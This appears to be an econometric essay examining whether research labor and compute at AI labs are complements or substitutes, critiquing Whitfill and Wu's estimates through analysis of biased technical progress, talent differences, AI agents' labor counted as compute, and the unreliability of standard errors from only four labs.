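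This last case matters for the estimate of 2.58. If the omitted efficiency term is the only problem, the estimate can exceed 1 when labor and compute are complements only if labor's efficiency relative to compute's grew faster than labor's relative price. Year constants would absorb the efficiency term if every lab's algorithms improved at the same rate, which is one reason to include them despite their drawbacks.

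Economists first noticed the bias toward 1 in data for whole economies. Antràs (2004), in *Is the U.S. Aggregate Production Function Cobb-Douglas?*, estimated σ between capital and labor for the American private sector from 1948 to 1998. Like Ernst Berndt in an influential earlier study, he found a σ close to 1 when he assumed that technological progress is neutral, meaning that it raises the productivity of capital and labor in the same proportion.

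Antràs showed that this result comes largely from the assumption of neutral progress. After the Second World War, capital per worker rose steadily while the shares of income going to capital and labor stayed stable. If progress is neutral, shares can stay stable as capital per worker rises only if σ is 1. If progress instead makes labor more efficient, and wages rise in step with that efficiency, δ is −1 and the regression gives 1 whatever the true σ. When Antràs allowed progress to favor one input, the estimates of σ were generally well below 1.

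León-Ledesma, McAdam and Willman found a similar pattern in 2012. They created 5,000 artificial data sets of 50 years each for several true values of σ and several kinds of progress, then estimated σ while assuming, often wrongly, that progress was neutral. The estimates were generally closer to 1 than the true values, whether the inputs were complements or substitutes. In the American data, assuming neutral progress gave a σ indistinguishable from 1, while allowing both inputs to improve at their own rates gave 0.4 to 0.7, depending on the statistical method.

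In a simulation with a true σ of 0.5 and progress that made only capital more efficient, León-Ledesma and colleagues obtained a typical estimate of 0.77. This seems to contradict the formula because the estimate is biased toward 1, not away from it. But in their artificial economy, the rental price of capital rises as capital becomes more efficient, so that income shares stay realistic. On their settings, labor then becomes slightly cheaper relative to capital, and δ is negative. They also fitted the production function together with the price equations, so the formula doesn't apply exactly. In AI, compute became cheaper as it became more efficient, so the single price equation gives an estimate biased away from 1.

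### Why trends alone cannot reveal σ

The efficiency term causes a deeper problem because nobody observes A and B directly. As Oberfield and Raval summarize the result, Peter Diamond, Daniel McFadden and Miguel Rodriguez proved in 1978 that σ can't be identified from one economy's history of output, inputs and marginal products alone. A wide range of values of σ will fit the same history, each combined with a different pattern of biased progress.

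The extended price equation shows why. Choose any σ other than 1 and solve for the efficiency term:

ln(A/B) = (ln(K/L) − constant − σ ln(w/r))/(σ − 1)

If relative efficiency followed this path, the chosen σ fits every observation perfectly. The table applies the same reasoning to the hypothetical lab, calculating the σ implied by the change in efficiency.

| Change in compute's efficiency relative to labor's | Implied σ |
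|---|---|
| Rises 100-fold | 1.5 |
| Rises tenfold | 1.8 |
| Stays constant | 2.6 |
| Falls to 1/10 | No value fits |
| Falls to 1/100 | −0.6, which is impossible |
| Falls to 1/400 | 0 |
| Falls to 1/4,000 | 0.38 |
| Falls to 1/1,000,000 | 0.68 |

Whitfill and Wu's two specifications are both rows of this table. The first assumes that compute's efficiency stays constant. The second divides research compute by the size of a frontier training run, which amounts to assuming that efficiency falls in proportion as training runs grow. Training compute grew 4,000-fold in the example, so the second specification gives 0.38. The specifications therefore differ only in the efficiency trend they assume, which is unobserved.

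An assumption halfway between these two is that researchers can extrapolate well enough from small experiments that the compute they need grows only with the square root of the compute in the frontier training run. The efficiency of compute then falls to about 1/63 of its earlier level. The implied σ is −1, which is impossible and does not lie between the other two values. The example shows complements only if the efficiency of compute fell at least 400-fold relative to that of labor, which would require experiments to become much more demanding, researchers to become much more productive, or both.

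Economists get around the impossibility result by making an assumption about how progress behaves. Antràs notes that if efficiency grows at a constant exponential rate, researchers can separate its effect from that of prices. The efficiency term becomes a steady trend, and they estimate σ from the movements of prices around their own trend. León-Ledesma and colleagues challenged the received view in 2010 by identifying conditions under which researchers can estimate σ and the bias of progress together. For the AI labs, errors would dominate what is left after removing the trend.

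Oberfield and Raval explain that one way to estimate substitution is to find price movements that are independent of the bias of technical change. Wage differences between places can provide such movements for manufacturing. The fall in compute prices can't provide them for AI labs, because algorithms and experimental needs changed over the same years.

### The adjustment that gave 0.89

Whitfill and Wu's lowest total-compute estimate, 0.89, came from an attempt to account for algorithmic progress. A commenter on their forum post had pointed out that doubling the efficiency of software lets a lab run twice as many experiments on the same chips. Whitfill accepted the point, assumed that efficiency doubles every eight months, and added this improvement to the relative price of labor:

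ln(K/L) = constant + σ ln(wA/r)

The effective price of compute is now r/A, which is right. But the same reasoning also changes the quantity. If each chip does A times as much work, the lab is choosing AK units of effective compute, and the equation should be

ln(AK/L) = constant + σ ln(wA/r)

When σ = 1, a lab divides its spending between compute and labor in fixed proportions, so an improvement in algorithms does not change the number of chips per researcher. Under Whitfill's version, that number would rise in proportion to the improvement.

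The paper's appendix also describes the adjustment as a change in how compute prices are calculated. As Whitfill noted, efficiency cancels out in the frontier-experiments regression and should not affect the result. But the appendix reports a change from −0.103 to −0.127, which suggests that the paper used the new price series in both regressions without adjusting the quantities.

The published slopes are enough for an approximate correction if efficiency, prices and compute per employee all grew steadily. The original slope, 2.583, is then the growth rate of compute per employee divided by that of the relative price. The adjusted slope, 0.893, is the same growth rate divided by the combined growth of the relative price and efficiency. Dividing one slope by the other gives

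1 + δ = 2.583/0.893 = 2.89

and the formula for biased progress then gives

σ = 1 + (2.583 − 1)/2.89 = 1.55

The corrected estimate is lower than 2.58 but still indicates that labor and compute are substitutes. Recalculating it with the yearly data would give a somewhat different number, because the series did not grow perfectly steadily, but the result is unlikely to fall below 1. In any data set, the corrected slope equals Whitfill's slope of 0.893 plus the slope from regressing ln A on the adjusted relative price. For the total to fall below 1, the second slope would have to be below 0.107. With steady growth, labor would then have to become about 6,000 times as expensive relative to compute every year, whereas the two published slopes imply an annual rise of about 73%.

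The difference between the two adjustments grows with the assumed speed of algorithmic progress, as the same approximation shows.

| Time for algorithmic efficiency to double | σ when only the price is adjusted | σ when price and quantity are adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| No progress | 2.58 | 2.58 |
| 24 months | 1.58 | 1.97 |
| 12 months | 1.14 | 1.70 |
| 8 months | 0.89 | 1.55 |
| 4 months | 0.54 | 1.33 |

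If only the price of compute is adjusted for progress, a fast enough rate of progress turns any positive slope into evidence that labor and compute are complements. Adjusting the quantity of compute as well, which is the consistent correction, moves the estimated elasticity of substitution (σ) toward 1 but never past it. With equal weights and fixed compute, a thousandfold increase in labor raises research effort about 16-fold if σ is 0.89 and about 180-fold if σ is 1.55.

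The corrected estimate is still imprecise. Shrinking the original standard error of 0.68 in the same proportion as the estimate's distance from 1 gives about 0.23, so two standard errors either side of the corrected estimate span roughly 1.1 to 2.0. That range ignores the spurious-regression problem. If other causes, such as a growing need for large experiments, raised compute per employee at given prices, the true σ could be much lower.

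The assumed rate of progress is also uncertain, because it describes language models in general and not research experiments. One commenter argued that experiments testing small changes to a model's architecture or data should become more efficient at the same rate as running the model. Another expected the efficiency of experiments to improve more slowly, in which case the consistent correction would give an estimate between 1.55 and 2.58.

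Compute-augmenting progress can also remove the limit on a software-only explosion that arises when labor and compute are complements. If better algorithms multiply research compute as much as they multiply automated labor, effective research effort grows in proportion to A for any value of σ. The condition for an explosion is then φ + λ > 1, whether the two inputs are complements or substitutes.

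Whitfill examined a version in which experiments and automated labor improve at different rates. In that version, σ matters only if one of them would improve explosively and the other would not. Whitfill called this conclusion an update to their earlier view. The conclusion assumes that experiments do not become more demanding as models grow, which is the same assumption that separates the two specifications.

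### Inputs that grew at very different rates

In response to Tom Davidson's Forethought article on compute bottlenecks, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt drew a conclusion from the shared trend without running a regression. He estimated that compute for AI experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude in the 13 years since AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition model, while labor devoted to frontier AI research had grown by only three or perhaps four.

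Greenblatt argued that if labor and compute were strong complements, their very different growth rates should have made one of them a hard bottleneck. Either more researchers would have been almost useless in the early years, when compute was scarce, or more compute would be almost useless now. He found neither plausible. For instance, he thought more labor would have brought serious gains three or four years earlier, when labs had a hundredth of the compute.

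The CES function gives a sense of the size of the problem. On Greenblatt's figures, compute per researcher rose at least 10,000-fold. If efficiency is constant and σ is 0.5, the gain in research from 1% more compute should have fallen 10,000-fold relative to the gain from 1% more labor. With the same constant efficiency, it should have fallen 40-fold at a σ of 0.71, which Davidson used as an example, and about sixfold at 0.83.

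Davidson found the argument "pretty compelling" against the simple model and concluded that σ in that model should be above 0.83. Greenblatt added that if labor and compute were complements, companies would spend a shrinking share of their budgets on compute as chips became cheaper, a prediction he considered clearly false.

One researcher on the four-lab study objected that σ can't be inferred from quantities alone. Relative prices had also changed by orders of magnitude, so the ratio of compute to labor should have changed too unless the inputs are perfect complements. This is correct, but accounting for prices still doesn't make the inputs complements in the simple model. If labor became 73% more expensive relative to compute each year, as the published slopes suggest, its relative price rose about 1,300-fold in 13 years. A rise in compute per researcher of 10,000- to 100,000-fold then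 implies a σ of 1.3 to 1.6. Extending that rate back to 2012 is a rough assumption, but the relative price would have to have risen more than 10,000-fold for even the lower estimate to fall below 1.

In another defense, a participant in the discussion suggested that labor productivity may have risen enough to keep up with compute. The impossibility result allows this, but to keep the two inputs in balance, each researcher would have had to become 10,000 times as productive relative to each unit of compute. Algorithmic progress widened the gap. If efficiency doubled every eight months, each unit of compute became about 700,000 times as productive over the same 13 years.

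Davidson's main reply was to count frontier experiments instead of compute. He guessed that the number a lab could run had fallen slightly over the previous decade. He estimated that labor had grown about a hundredfold, or perhaps tenfold after allowing for duplicated work and less able recruits. If the ratio of labor to experiments rose only tenfold, the history is consistent with the two being complements. At a σ of 0.71, if the inputs had equal weight before that rise, unlimited further labor could still slightly more than double research effort.

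This version is also consistent with the growth in compute spending, but so are substitutes in the simple model.

Davidson himself had raised a difficulty for the frontier version. Training runs had grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so a shortage of frontier experiments should have slowed algorithmic progress, but he saw no slowdown. Another participant replied that individual labs need not have faced a shortage. A lab that spends $100 million on a model instead of $1 million can still devote half its training compute to 500 experiments, each a thousandth the size of the final run. Davidson thought labs had expanded their frontier runs faster than their total compute, but said he was not confident.

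Greenblatt also imagined a company with OpenAI's resources whose staff thought ten times more slowly and whose best researcher was only as good as OpenAI's median technical employee. Greenblatt expected this company to make progress perhaps ten times more slowly than OpenAI. If so, a company with much faster and better researchers should be able to move much faster than OpenAI, since there is no reason for the gains to stop at exactly the present level of human ability.

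Davidson pointed out that under strong complements, the slow company could not use more compute, because its staff could not write enough code to use the chips they already had. Researchers at real labs say they want more compute, so a defender of complements could reply that the balance happens to lie near the present human level. But Davidson found it implausible that extra compute would be useless to the slow company, which could run automated searches over model designs or test every idea at a larger scale. He thought this was probably the strongest argument against the frontier version, though not a decisive one.

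## Differences in talent, and AI that does part of the work

If Greenblatt's slow company employed as many people as OpenAI, the two would have the same measured labor in a regression that uses headcount. Whitfill and Wu use headcount, and acknowledge that it ignores differences in skill and speed. The price-based estimate of σ is biased if labs that pay more hire better people, and the output-based estimate is biased if talented people prefer labs with more chips. Since about 2025, AI systems have also done research work. Headcounts leave this work out, and labs' records count the chips it uses as compute.

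### Better pay for better researchers

Write N for headcount and q for the average quality of researchers, so that labor L equals qN. Someone with a q of 2 does the work of two people with a q of 1. Quality then enters the price-based equation in the same way as the labor efficiency B in earlier sections:

ln(K/N) = constant + σ ln(w/r) + (1 − σ) ln q

Let κ be the percentage by which quality rises when the relative price of labor rises by 1%. A regression that leaves quality out then approaches

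σ + (1 − σ)κ

The regression estimate is a weighted average of σ and 1. If κ is 0.6, the estimate is 0.8 when the true σ is 0.5, and 1.4 when σ is 2.

If pay fully reflects quality and nothing else moves the relative price, κ is 1 and the estimate of σ is exactly 1. Suppose a lab replaces its staff with half as many people, each twice as good and twice as well paid. Its research, chips and wage bill stay the same, but pay per head and compute per head both double, so the estimate is 1 whatever the true value of σ.

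κ depends on which price movements the regression uses. In the total-compute estimate, most of the movement comes from chips getting cheaper, which has little to do with the quality of staff. In the hypothetical lab from earlier sections, labor became ten times as expensive relative to compute, and the estimated σ was 2.6. If the lab's researchers also became 20% better, κ is only 0.08 and the true σ is 2.7. The true σ would be 0.5, making labor and compute complements, only if the researchers had become 16,000 times as good.

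Including a constant for each year would help control for shared trends, but it would make the problem of differences in talent worse. The constants remove the fall in chip prices that all labs share, leaving mainly differences in pay, which may largely reflect differences in talent between labs. The manufacturing studies adjust wages for education and experience, but nobody has published comparable data for AI labs.

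### What lab constants leave in

Lab constants absorb permanent differences in quality but not changes in a lab's team, and the frontier labs' teams have changed a lot. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and John Schulman, one of OpenAI's co-founders, moved there in 2024. A move like that lowers quality at one lab in the sample and raises it at another in the same year, so year constants don't remove the effect either.

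Pay can also rise with no change in quality. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered members of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. At a lab with 1,000 employees, one such payment adds $100,000 to average pay for the year, regardless of how much the recipient contributes to the research. If a lab has to pay more to keep the same people because a rival is bidding for them, labor has become more expensive, which is the kind of price change the regression needs. If the lab pays more because it has hired better people, the increase is misleading, and data on average pay alone can't distinguish the two cases.

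Quality may also fall as pay rises. During a hiring spree, a lab may bid up wages and still have to accept weaker candidates, or it may raise everyone's pay after a founder leaves. κ is then negative, and the estimate moves away from 1. This could help explain the frontier-experiments estimate of −0.10, which is too low to be a weighted average of 1 and any possible σ. With perfect complements (σ = 0), the estimate equals κ, so a κ of −0.10 would produce this result.

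Whitfill and Wu's wage data complicate this further, because they come in two kinds. The formula above applies where the wage is average pay from company accounts. Elsewhere they used the pay of research scientists at one standard grade, which holds quality roughly fixed. If a lab hires a larger proportion of senior people, its average quality rises but the recorded wage does not. At a given standard wage, compute per head then rises in proportion to quality. Writing w₃ for the wage at the standard grade, the equation becomes

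ln(K/N) = constant + σ ln(w₃/r) + ln q

Quality now has a coefficient of 1 instead of 1 − σ. If quality rose while labor was becoming relatively more expensive, the estimate is biased toward substitution whatever the true σ. For example, if quality rises by 0.2% for each 1% rise in the relative price, a true σ of 0.5 gives an estimate of 0.7, and a true σ of 2 gives 2.2. If average talent instead fell as labs grew, the bias is toward complementarity.

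All of this assumes that a better researcher is equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones. But a researcher with good judgment may also get more out of each chip by choosing better experiments. Suppose a 1% improvement in quality makes labor 1% more effective and compute θ% more effective. The quality term becomes (1 − σ)(1 − θ) ln q. It is zero when θ is 1, because quality then improves both inputs equally and cancels out of the price equation. If judgment improves the use of compute more than it increases how much work people get done, θ is above 1 and the bias reverses.

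### Talent that follows compute

Researchers have good reason to prefer labs where they can run many experiments. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in a 2025 interview that the people he was recruiting wanted as few staff as possible reporting to them and as many chips as possible. If such preferences are common, labs with more compute per person also have more talented researchers. An output-based regression that measures labor by headcount will then attribute to compute the output that came from the researchers' talent.

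Suppose compute and labor have equal weights of 0.5, and quality rises by 0.3% for each 1% increase in compute per researcher. Ignoring curvature, the regression gives a coefficient of 0.65 for compute and 0.35 for labor. Someone using these figures to forecast the effect of automated researchers would underestimate the immediate gain from additional labor.

Sorting also makes the curvature used to estimate σ look smaller. In this example, a lab with ten times the usual compute per head has researchers twice as good as usual, so its ratio of compute to quality-adjusted labor is only five times the usual one. The apparent tenfold imbalance therefore lowers output less (or raises it less, if the inputs are substitutes) than a true tenfold imbalance would. The coefficient on the squared term shrinks to 49% of its true size. Converting it with the distorted weights gives a σ of 0.65 when the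 true value is 0.5, and 1.37 when the true value is 2.

Lab constants again account only for differences between labs that stay the same over time. They don't correct the bias when a lab raises money, buys chips and then attracts stronger applicants, because both its compute and the quality of its researchers have changed. Controlling for researchers' measured ability, for example through their publication records, would remove part of the bias.

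### How much AI labor the labs use

Whitfill and Wu could leave AI labor out of data ending in 2024, but nobody could do so now. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said that models abruptly went from handling about 20% of typical engineering tasks to about 80% in December 2025, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company's code*.

In its July 2026 announcement of GPT-5.6, quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI said that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Inference means running a finished model, here to write and test code for OpenAI's own staff. OpenAI did not say what the share was. It must have started at 1% or less, since a share cannot exceed 100%, but it could have ended at 5% or 50%.

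Growth is similarly fast for individual researchers. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that median use in the research department, measured in output tokens (the units of text a model produces), was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day by mid-August. Its second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026) put the median at $2,400. This increase fits Emberson's estimate in Epoch AI's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

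Over 250 working days, $2,400 a day comes to $600,000 a year. Junior research scientists at OpenAI earn roughly $350,000, by Epoch AI's figures, though the company's average stock award is much larger. Compute use is priced at what OpenAI charges outside developers, which may be well above OpenAI's own costs. But the median understates total use, because a few people use far more than the rest. In August a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 a day, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports up to $23,000 a day among researchers by November. OpenAI also counts everyone in its research organization as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

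The amount of labor this represents is harder to estimate. In August, OpenAI's agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. If an agent's day were as productive as a person's, the research organization would have had about four times as much labor as its human staff alone provided.

Surveys suggest a smaller effect. METR asked 349 technical workers in early 2026 how much AI had increased the value of their work, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. The median answer for speed was 3 times. Workers may be faster mainly because they take on extra tasks that AI makes easy but that matter less. METR suspects that even the answers about value are too high. In an earlier METR study, developers overestimated AI's effect on the time their tasks took by 40 percentage points on average. If AI nonetheless doubled the value of OpenAI researchers'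 work, an agent's day was worth about a third of a human day, or about an eighth if the multiplier was 1.4.

Agents also do some kinds of research work far more than others. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of their output at OpenAI in August, and people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record that month. That would be expected if more labor makes labs want more experiments, but OpenAI notes that its available compute had also grown significantly.

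### AI labor recorded as compute

If researchers become more expensive, a lab can respond by running more AI agents. This replaces human labor with AI labor, and it is not evidence of whether either can replace experiments. But because the agents run on chips, the lab's recorded compute per employee rises along with the price of labor, which looks like a high σ.

A hypothetical lab shows how much this can matter. It has 1,000 researchers in both 2024 and 2026 and pays them $1 million each. In 2024 it buys 1,000 units of compute at $1 million each and uses them all for experiments. By 2026 a unit costs $500,000. The lab buys 3,450 units, using 2,450 for experiments and 1,000 for AI agents. With the agents' help, the staff do the work of 2,000 researchers. Wages and agents together cost $1.5 billion, so the work of one 2024 researcher now costs $750,000.

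| What counts as compute and labor | Rise in compute per unit of labor | Rise in the relative price of labor | Implied σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All research compute; human researchers | 3.45-fold | 2-fold | 1.8 |
| Experiments only; human researchers | 2.45-fold | 2-fold | 1.3 |
| Experiments only; humans and AI together | 1.23-fold | 1.5-fold | 0.5 |

The true σ is 0.5, but the usual way of counting makes labor and compute look like strong substitutes when they are strong complements. Correcting this requires taking inference out of compute, counting the agents' work as labor, and including their cost in the price of labor.

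For the general case, let i be inference's share of research compute, m the factor by which AI multiplies the lab's labor, and s the share of wages in the combined cost of human and AI labor. The usual way of counting adds this error to ln(K/N):

−ln(1 − i) + (1 − σ) ln m − σ ln s

In the example, i is 0.29, m is 2 and s is two thirds, so recorded compute per researcher is about 2.4 times what it would be without the error. When σ is below 1 and AI adds to labor, no part of the expression can be negative, so the error always raises recorded compute per researcher. When σ is above 1, the middle part is negative and partly offsets the others.

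The correction is only as accurate as the estimate of m. If the agents in the example had raised the lab's labor by half instead of doubling it, σ would be 0.7. If they had tripled it, matching the speedup METR's respondents reported, a unit of labor would cost $500,000. The relative price would then be the same as in 2024, but experiments per unit of labor would have fallen by 18%, which no value of σ can explain.

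Even with accurate records, researchers could learn little from chip prices about substitution between AI labor and experiments, because both use the same chips. OpenAI can reassign chips quickly. When it restricted work on its Astra models in August 2026, the chips allocated to reinforcement-learning training and experiments on those models fell by 59% in a week, and similar work on other models offset about 85% of the decline. Cheaper chips make both AI labor and experiments cheaper. AI labor becomes cheaper relative to experiments mainly when models do more useful work per chip, which neither wages nor rental prices measure.

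### Why two more years of data could make the estimate worse

Whitfill and Wu's data cover only four labs and end in 2024, so adding 2025 and 2026 should help. But labor is most expensive relative to compute in those years, so errors in the new data would tilt the fitted line more than errors in the middle of the sample.

How much the errors change the estimated σ depends on what else the regression controls for. Whitfill and Wu's published slopes imply that, under steady growth, the relative price of labor rises by 73% a year. At that rate, for a single lab observed every year from 2014 to 2026, a 2.4-fold error in 2026 alone, as in the example, raises the estimate by only about 0.05, because the price trend is so large. For a lab observed only from 2022 to 2026, as Anthropic would be, the same error raises it by about 0.3.

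The same error distorts the estimate of σ more if the regression also removes a steady trend, because the estimate then depends on departures from that trend. Suppose the relative price typically departs from its trend by 15% in either direction. If it is 15% above trend in 2026, the error raises the estimate over the full 13 years by nearly 0.5. If it is 15% below, the estimate falls by as much. With a true σ of 0.8, one year of unrecorded AI labor could thus push the estimate well above 1 or down to about 0.3.

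A separate constant for 2026 would absorb the error if every lab used AI equally, but it would also remove the price movements that all labs shared that year. Even with this constant, labs that adopted AI faster would appear to have substituted compute for people. With use doubling every month, a yearly average would combine months in which AI did very different amounts of work.

Better accounting would separate human labor, experiments and inference used for research, as Cunningham and colleagues do in their model. They found no data on inference's share of research spending and ask labs to publish that share, by type of work and over time. Labs would need some care to separate inference that does labor, such as running an agent that writes code, from inference that may be part of an experiment, such as testing a model or generating training data.

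Spending on inference would still have to be converted into labor. Cunningham and colleagues suggest multiplying inference compute by a term for the model's capability. Existing estimates imply that one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores, is worth about 16% to 35% more inference compute. Those estimates combine two studies of different tasks and different generations of models, so the conversion is rough. METR (2026) more directly compares the cost of achieving the same research improvement with AI systems and with people. METR warns that reports of AI contributions to such research problems favor successes. A conversion based on those reports would overstate how much labor the AI systems supply.

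## What four labs can and cannot show

A few more years of data, even if perfectly recorded, would add less information than the number of new observations suggests. Whitfill and Wu's main regressions have 27 observations, but each covers one year at one of four labs, and 11 come from DeepMind. A lab keeps most of its staff, chips and research plans from one year to the next, so each year's observation partly repeats the last.

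A small sample mainly makes an estimate of σ imprecise. If prices are unrelated to everything else that moves the compute-to-labor ratio, the estimate is right on average whether the regression uses 27 observations or 27,000, and chance is no more likely to push it toward substitution than toward complementarity. In a few cases a small sample also causes bias, but the more basic problem is that the published standard errors overstate the estimates' precision.

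### How much 27 observations are worth

Suppose the relative price follows a steady trend for 11 years, and errors in neighboring years have a correlation of 0.5. The ordinary standard error formula, which assumes independent errors, then gives only about 60% of the correct figure.

MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, give a simple formula for the cost of such repetition. If every lab supplies M observations, the true variance of the estimate exceeds the ordinary one by a factor of

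1 + (M − 1)ρ

where ρ here is the correlation between the contributions that a lab's different years make to the estimate. The four labs supply 6.75 observations each on average. With a correlation of 0.3, the 27 observations are worth about 10 independent ones, and with a correlation of 0.5, about 7. With perfect correlation they are worth 4, one for each lab.

Lab constants do not remove all the correlation among a lab's errors. MacKinnon and colleagues show that correlation remains if an influence matters more in some years than in others. For example, a cloud partnership that supplies more compute every year would leave the later years' errors correlated.

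### Clustered standard errors

Whitfill and Wu therefore used clustered standard errors. This method treats all the years of one lab as a cluster. It allows any pattern of correlation within a cluster but assumes that different clusters are independent. For the total-compute regression, the squared standard error is

c × the sum over labs of [share × (lab's own slope − pooled slope)]²

A lab's share is its part of the total variation in the relative price, after subtracting each lab's average. The factor c corrects for small samples and is about 1.6 here.

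If the relative price grew at the same steady rate at every lab, a lab's share would depend only on how many years of data it has, and would rise roughly with the cube of that number. The table assumes that the two observations missing from the published list of lab-years are OpenAI in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021.

| Lab | Observations | Share of the price variation |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 11 | 55.6% |
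| OpenAI | 10 | 41.7% |
| Anthropic | 4 | 2.5% |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 0.3% |

By this calculation, the total-compute estimate of 2.58 is essentially an average of two labs. DeepMind's own slope is 2.30, so the other three labs' slopes must average about 2.9, and nearly all of that average comes from OpenAI. With these numbers, the formula gives a standard error of 0.28, close to the published 0.34. The published error therefore mostly measures how much DeepMind's slope differs from OpenAI's.

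Two labs can have similar slopes by chance, or because both faced the same fall in chip prices and the same growth in training runs. The standard error formula also tends to understate the uncertainty when one lab supplies most of the variation, because that lab pulls the pooled slope toward its own and narrows the gap between them. If one lab supplied all the variation, the gap and the standard error would both be zero, however uncertain the estimate was.

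In simulations by MacKinnon and colleagues, tests based on the usual clustered formula have never been too cautious, but they can be far too lenient when one cluster is very large. In an extreme case with half the sample in one cluster, a test designed to give false alarms 5% of the time did so almost 50% of the time, even with 201 clusters. There is no safe minimum number of clusters, because the number needed depends on how similar they are. Twenty similar clusters can be enough. In the four-lab data, DeepMind supplies 41% of the observations.

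The guide finds that a formula based on leaving out one cluster at a time is usually more reliable. With the approximate shares above, the estimate would be about 2.9 without DeepMind and 2.3 without OpenAI, and would hardly change without either of the other two labs. The leave-one-out standard error is 0.40 instead of 0.28. Increasing the published standard error in the same proportion gives 0.48.

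Clustering by year as well as by lab would allow for shocks that hit every lab in the same year. It would not help much with shared influences that last several years, and the statistical theory for clustering in two directions is still developing.

### Recalculating the intervals

The ranges in earlier sections extend two standard errors on either side of an estimate, which is too narrow when the standard error comes from only four labs. A common remedy is to take the multiplier from Student's t distribution, with degrees of freedom equal to the number of clusters minus one. Four labs give three degrees of freedom, so a 95% interval extends 3.18 standard errors on either side.

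The table applies this multiplier to the clustered errors and to the Monte Carlo errors, which come from Whitfill and Wu's simulations of uncertainty in their data.

| Sample and specification | Estimate of σ | Interval with clustered error | Interval with Monte Carlo error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years, total compute | 2.58 | 1.5 to 3.7 | 0.5 to 4.7 |
| All years, frontier experiments | −0.10 | −0.7 to 0.5 | −1.4 to 1.2 |
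| 2020 onward, total compute | 1.49 | −0.7 to 3.6 | −0.5 to 3.5 |
| 2020 onward, frontier experiments | −0.77 | −2.2 to 0.7 | −2.6 to 1.0 |
| Without 2024, total compute | 2.64 | 1.2 to 4.1 | 1.2 to 4.1 |
| Without 2024, frontier experiments | −0.13 | −0.5 to 0.3 | −1.5 to 1.2 |

The confidence intervals for the two main estimates lie on opposite sides of 1 with clustered standard errors, but both include 1 with Monte Carlo errors, so neither estimate can then rule out complements or substitutes. For frontier experiments, this result depends on the size of the Monte Carlo error. The paper gives 0.42, but the earlier forum post gave 0.30, which would produce an interval of −1.1 to 0.9 and exclude 1.

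The total-compute estimate of 1.55, which adjusts both the price and quantity of compute for algorithmic progress, is also less certain than it looked. Including the Monte Carlo error widens its interval from 1.1–2.0 to about 0.8–2.3.

The results for DeepMind alone are missing from the table because a single cluster leaves no degrees of freedom. The clustered formula cannot produce a standard error from one lab, so the published standard error of 0.56 must come from a different formula.

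Even a multiplier of 3.18 may be too small. The theory behind it assumes that clusters are equal in size and that the correlation between observations within each cluster dies away quickly. MacKinnon and colleagues warn that the resulting intervals are often too narrow when there are few clusters. If the data really amount to two labs, there is one degree of freedom and the multiplier is 12.7. With the clustered error, the total-compute interval would then run from −1.8 to 6.9, which is too wide to be useful.

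### What the simulations leave out

Whitfill and Wu's simulations add random noise to each variable and use a clustered bootstrap, which builds each sample by drawing whole labs at random from the four, with replacement. The spread of the resulting estimates is the Monte Carlo error. It measures uncertainty better than the clustered error alone because much of the data is guesswork.

However, the added noise was independent for each variable, while many of the likely errors are shared. Every lab's research compute comes from the same one-third rule, and its chip prices come from the same source. Independent errors largely average out over 27 observations, but a shared drift does not. If the price of compute at every lab fell 10% a year faster than the data indicate, then with steady growth the total-compute estimate should be about 2.2 instead of 2.6. Simulations with independent noise would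 show little sign of this error.

Drawing from four very unequal labs is also a crude way to imitate sampling error. About 32% of the artificial samples contain no data from DeepMind, and about 6% contain neither DeepMind nor OpenAI, leaving only the short records of Anthropic and DeepSeek. In the sample from 2020 onward, the Monte Carlo error for total compute is 0.63, slightly smaller than the clustered error of 0.67, even though the Monte Carlo error is supposed to include an extra source of uncertainty.

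### Only sixteen bootstrap samples

MacKinnon and colleagues generally prefer the wild cluster bootstrap, which Colin Cameron, Jonah Gelbach and Douglas Miller introduced in 2008. It keeps every lab in every artificial sample. To test whether σ could be 1, a researcher would proceed as follows:

1. Fit the regression with σ fixed at 1 and record the errors.
2. Toss a coin for each lab, and reverse the sign of all that lab's errors if it lands tails.
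3. Add these errors to the values predicted with σ = 1 to create an artificial sample.
4. Estimate σ from the artificial sample and calculate how many standard errors it lies from 1.
5. Repeat, and count how often the artificial result is at least as extreme as the real one.

The resulting fraction is the p-value. Economists usually reject a hypothesis if its p-value is below 0.05.

Four labs allow only 2⁴ = 16 combinations of signs. One reproduces the real data, and the opposite one gives a result equally far from 1 in the other direction. At least two of the 16 samples are therefore as extreme as the real one, so a two-sided p-value can't fall below 2/16, or 0.125. This test could not reject σ = 1 at the usual 5% level, however large the estimate of σ. Five labs would lower the minimum p-value to 0.0625, and six to 0.031.

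Leaving out ties would allow a p-value of zero, but the data give no reason to prefer that answer. Webb (2014), in *Reworking Wild Bootstrap Based Inference for Clustered Errors*, notes that the p-values are not point identified, meaning the data determine only a range. His remedy replaces the coin toss with a draw from six possible weights, which gives 6⁴ = 1,296 combinations for four labs. This makes smaller p-values possible, but it cannot make up for the lack of independent labs. In Webb's simulations, the existing bootstrap methods performed poorly with fewer than eleven clusters.

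A placebo regression can also check the published standard errors. A researcher replaces the relative price with an artificial series that has no connection to the labs, tests whether its slope differs from zero, and repeats this many times with new series. A valid test at the 5% level should give a significant slope about 5% of the time. If the rate is much higher when the artificial series trend upward as prices did, the published standard errors are too small.

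### The weak instrument

Whitfill and Wu use local wages as an instrument for the relative price. If local wages have only a small and uncertain effect on that price, chance can greatly change the estimate of σ, and the usual standard error doesn't reliably reflect this.

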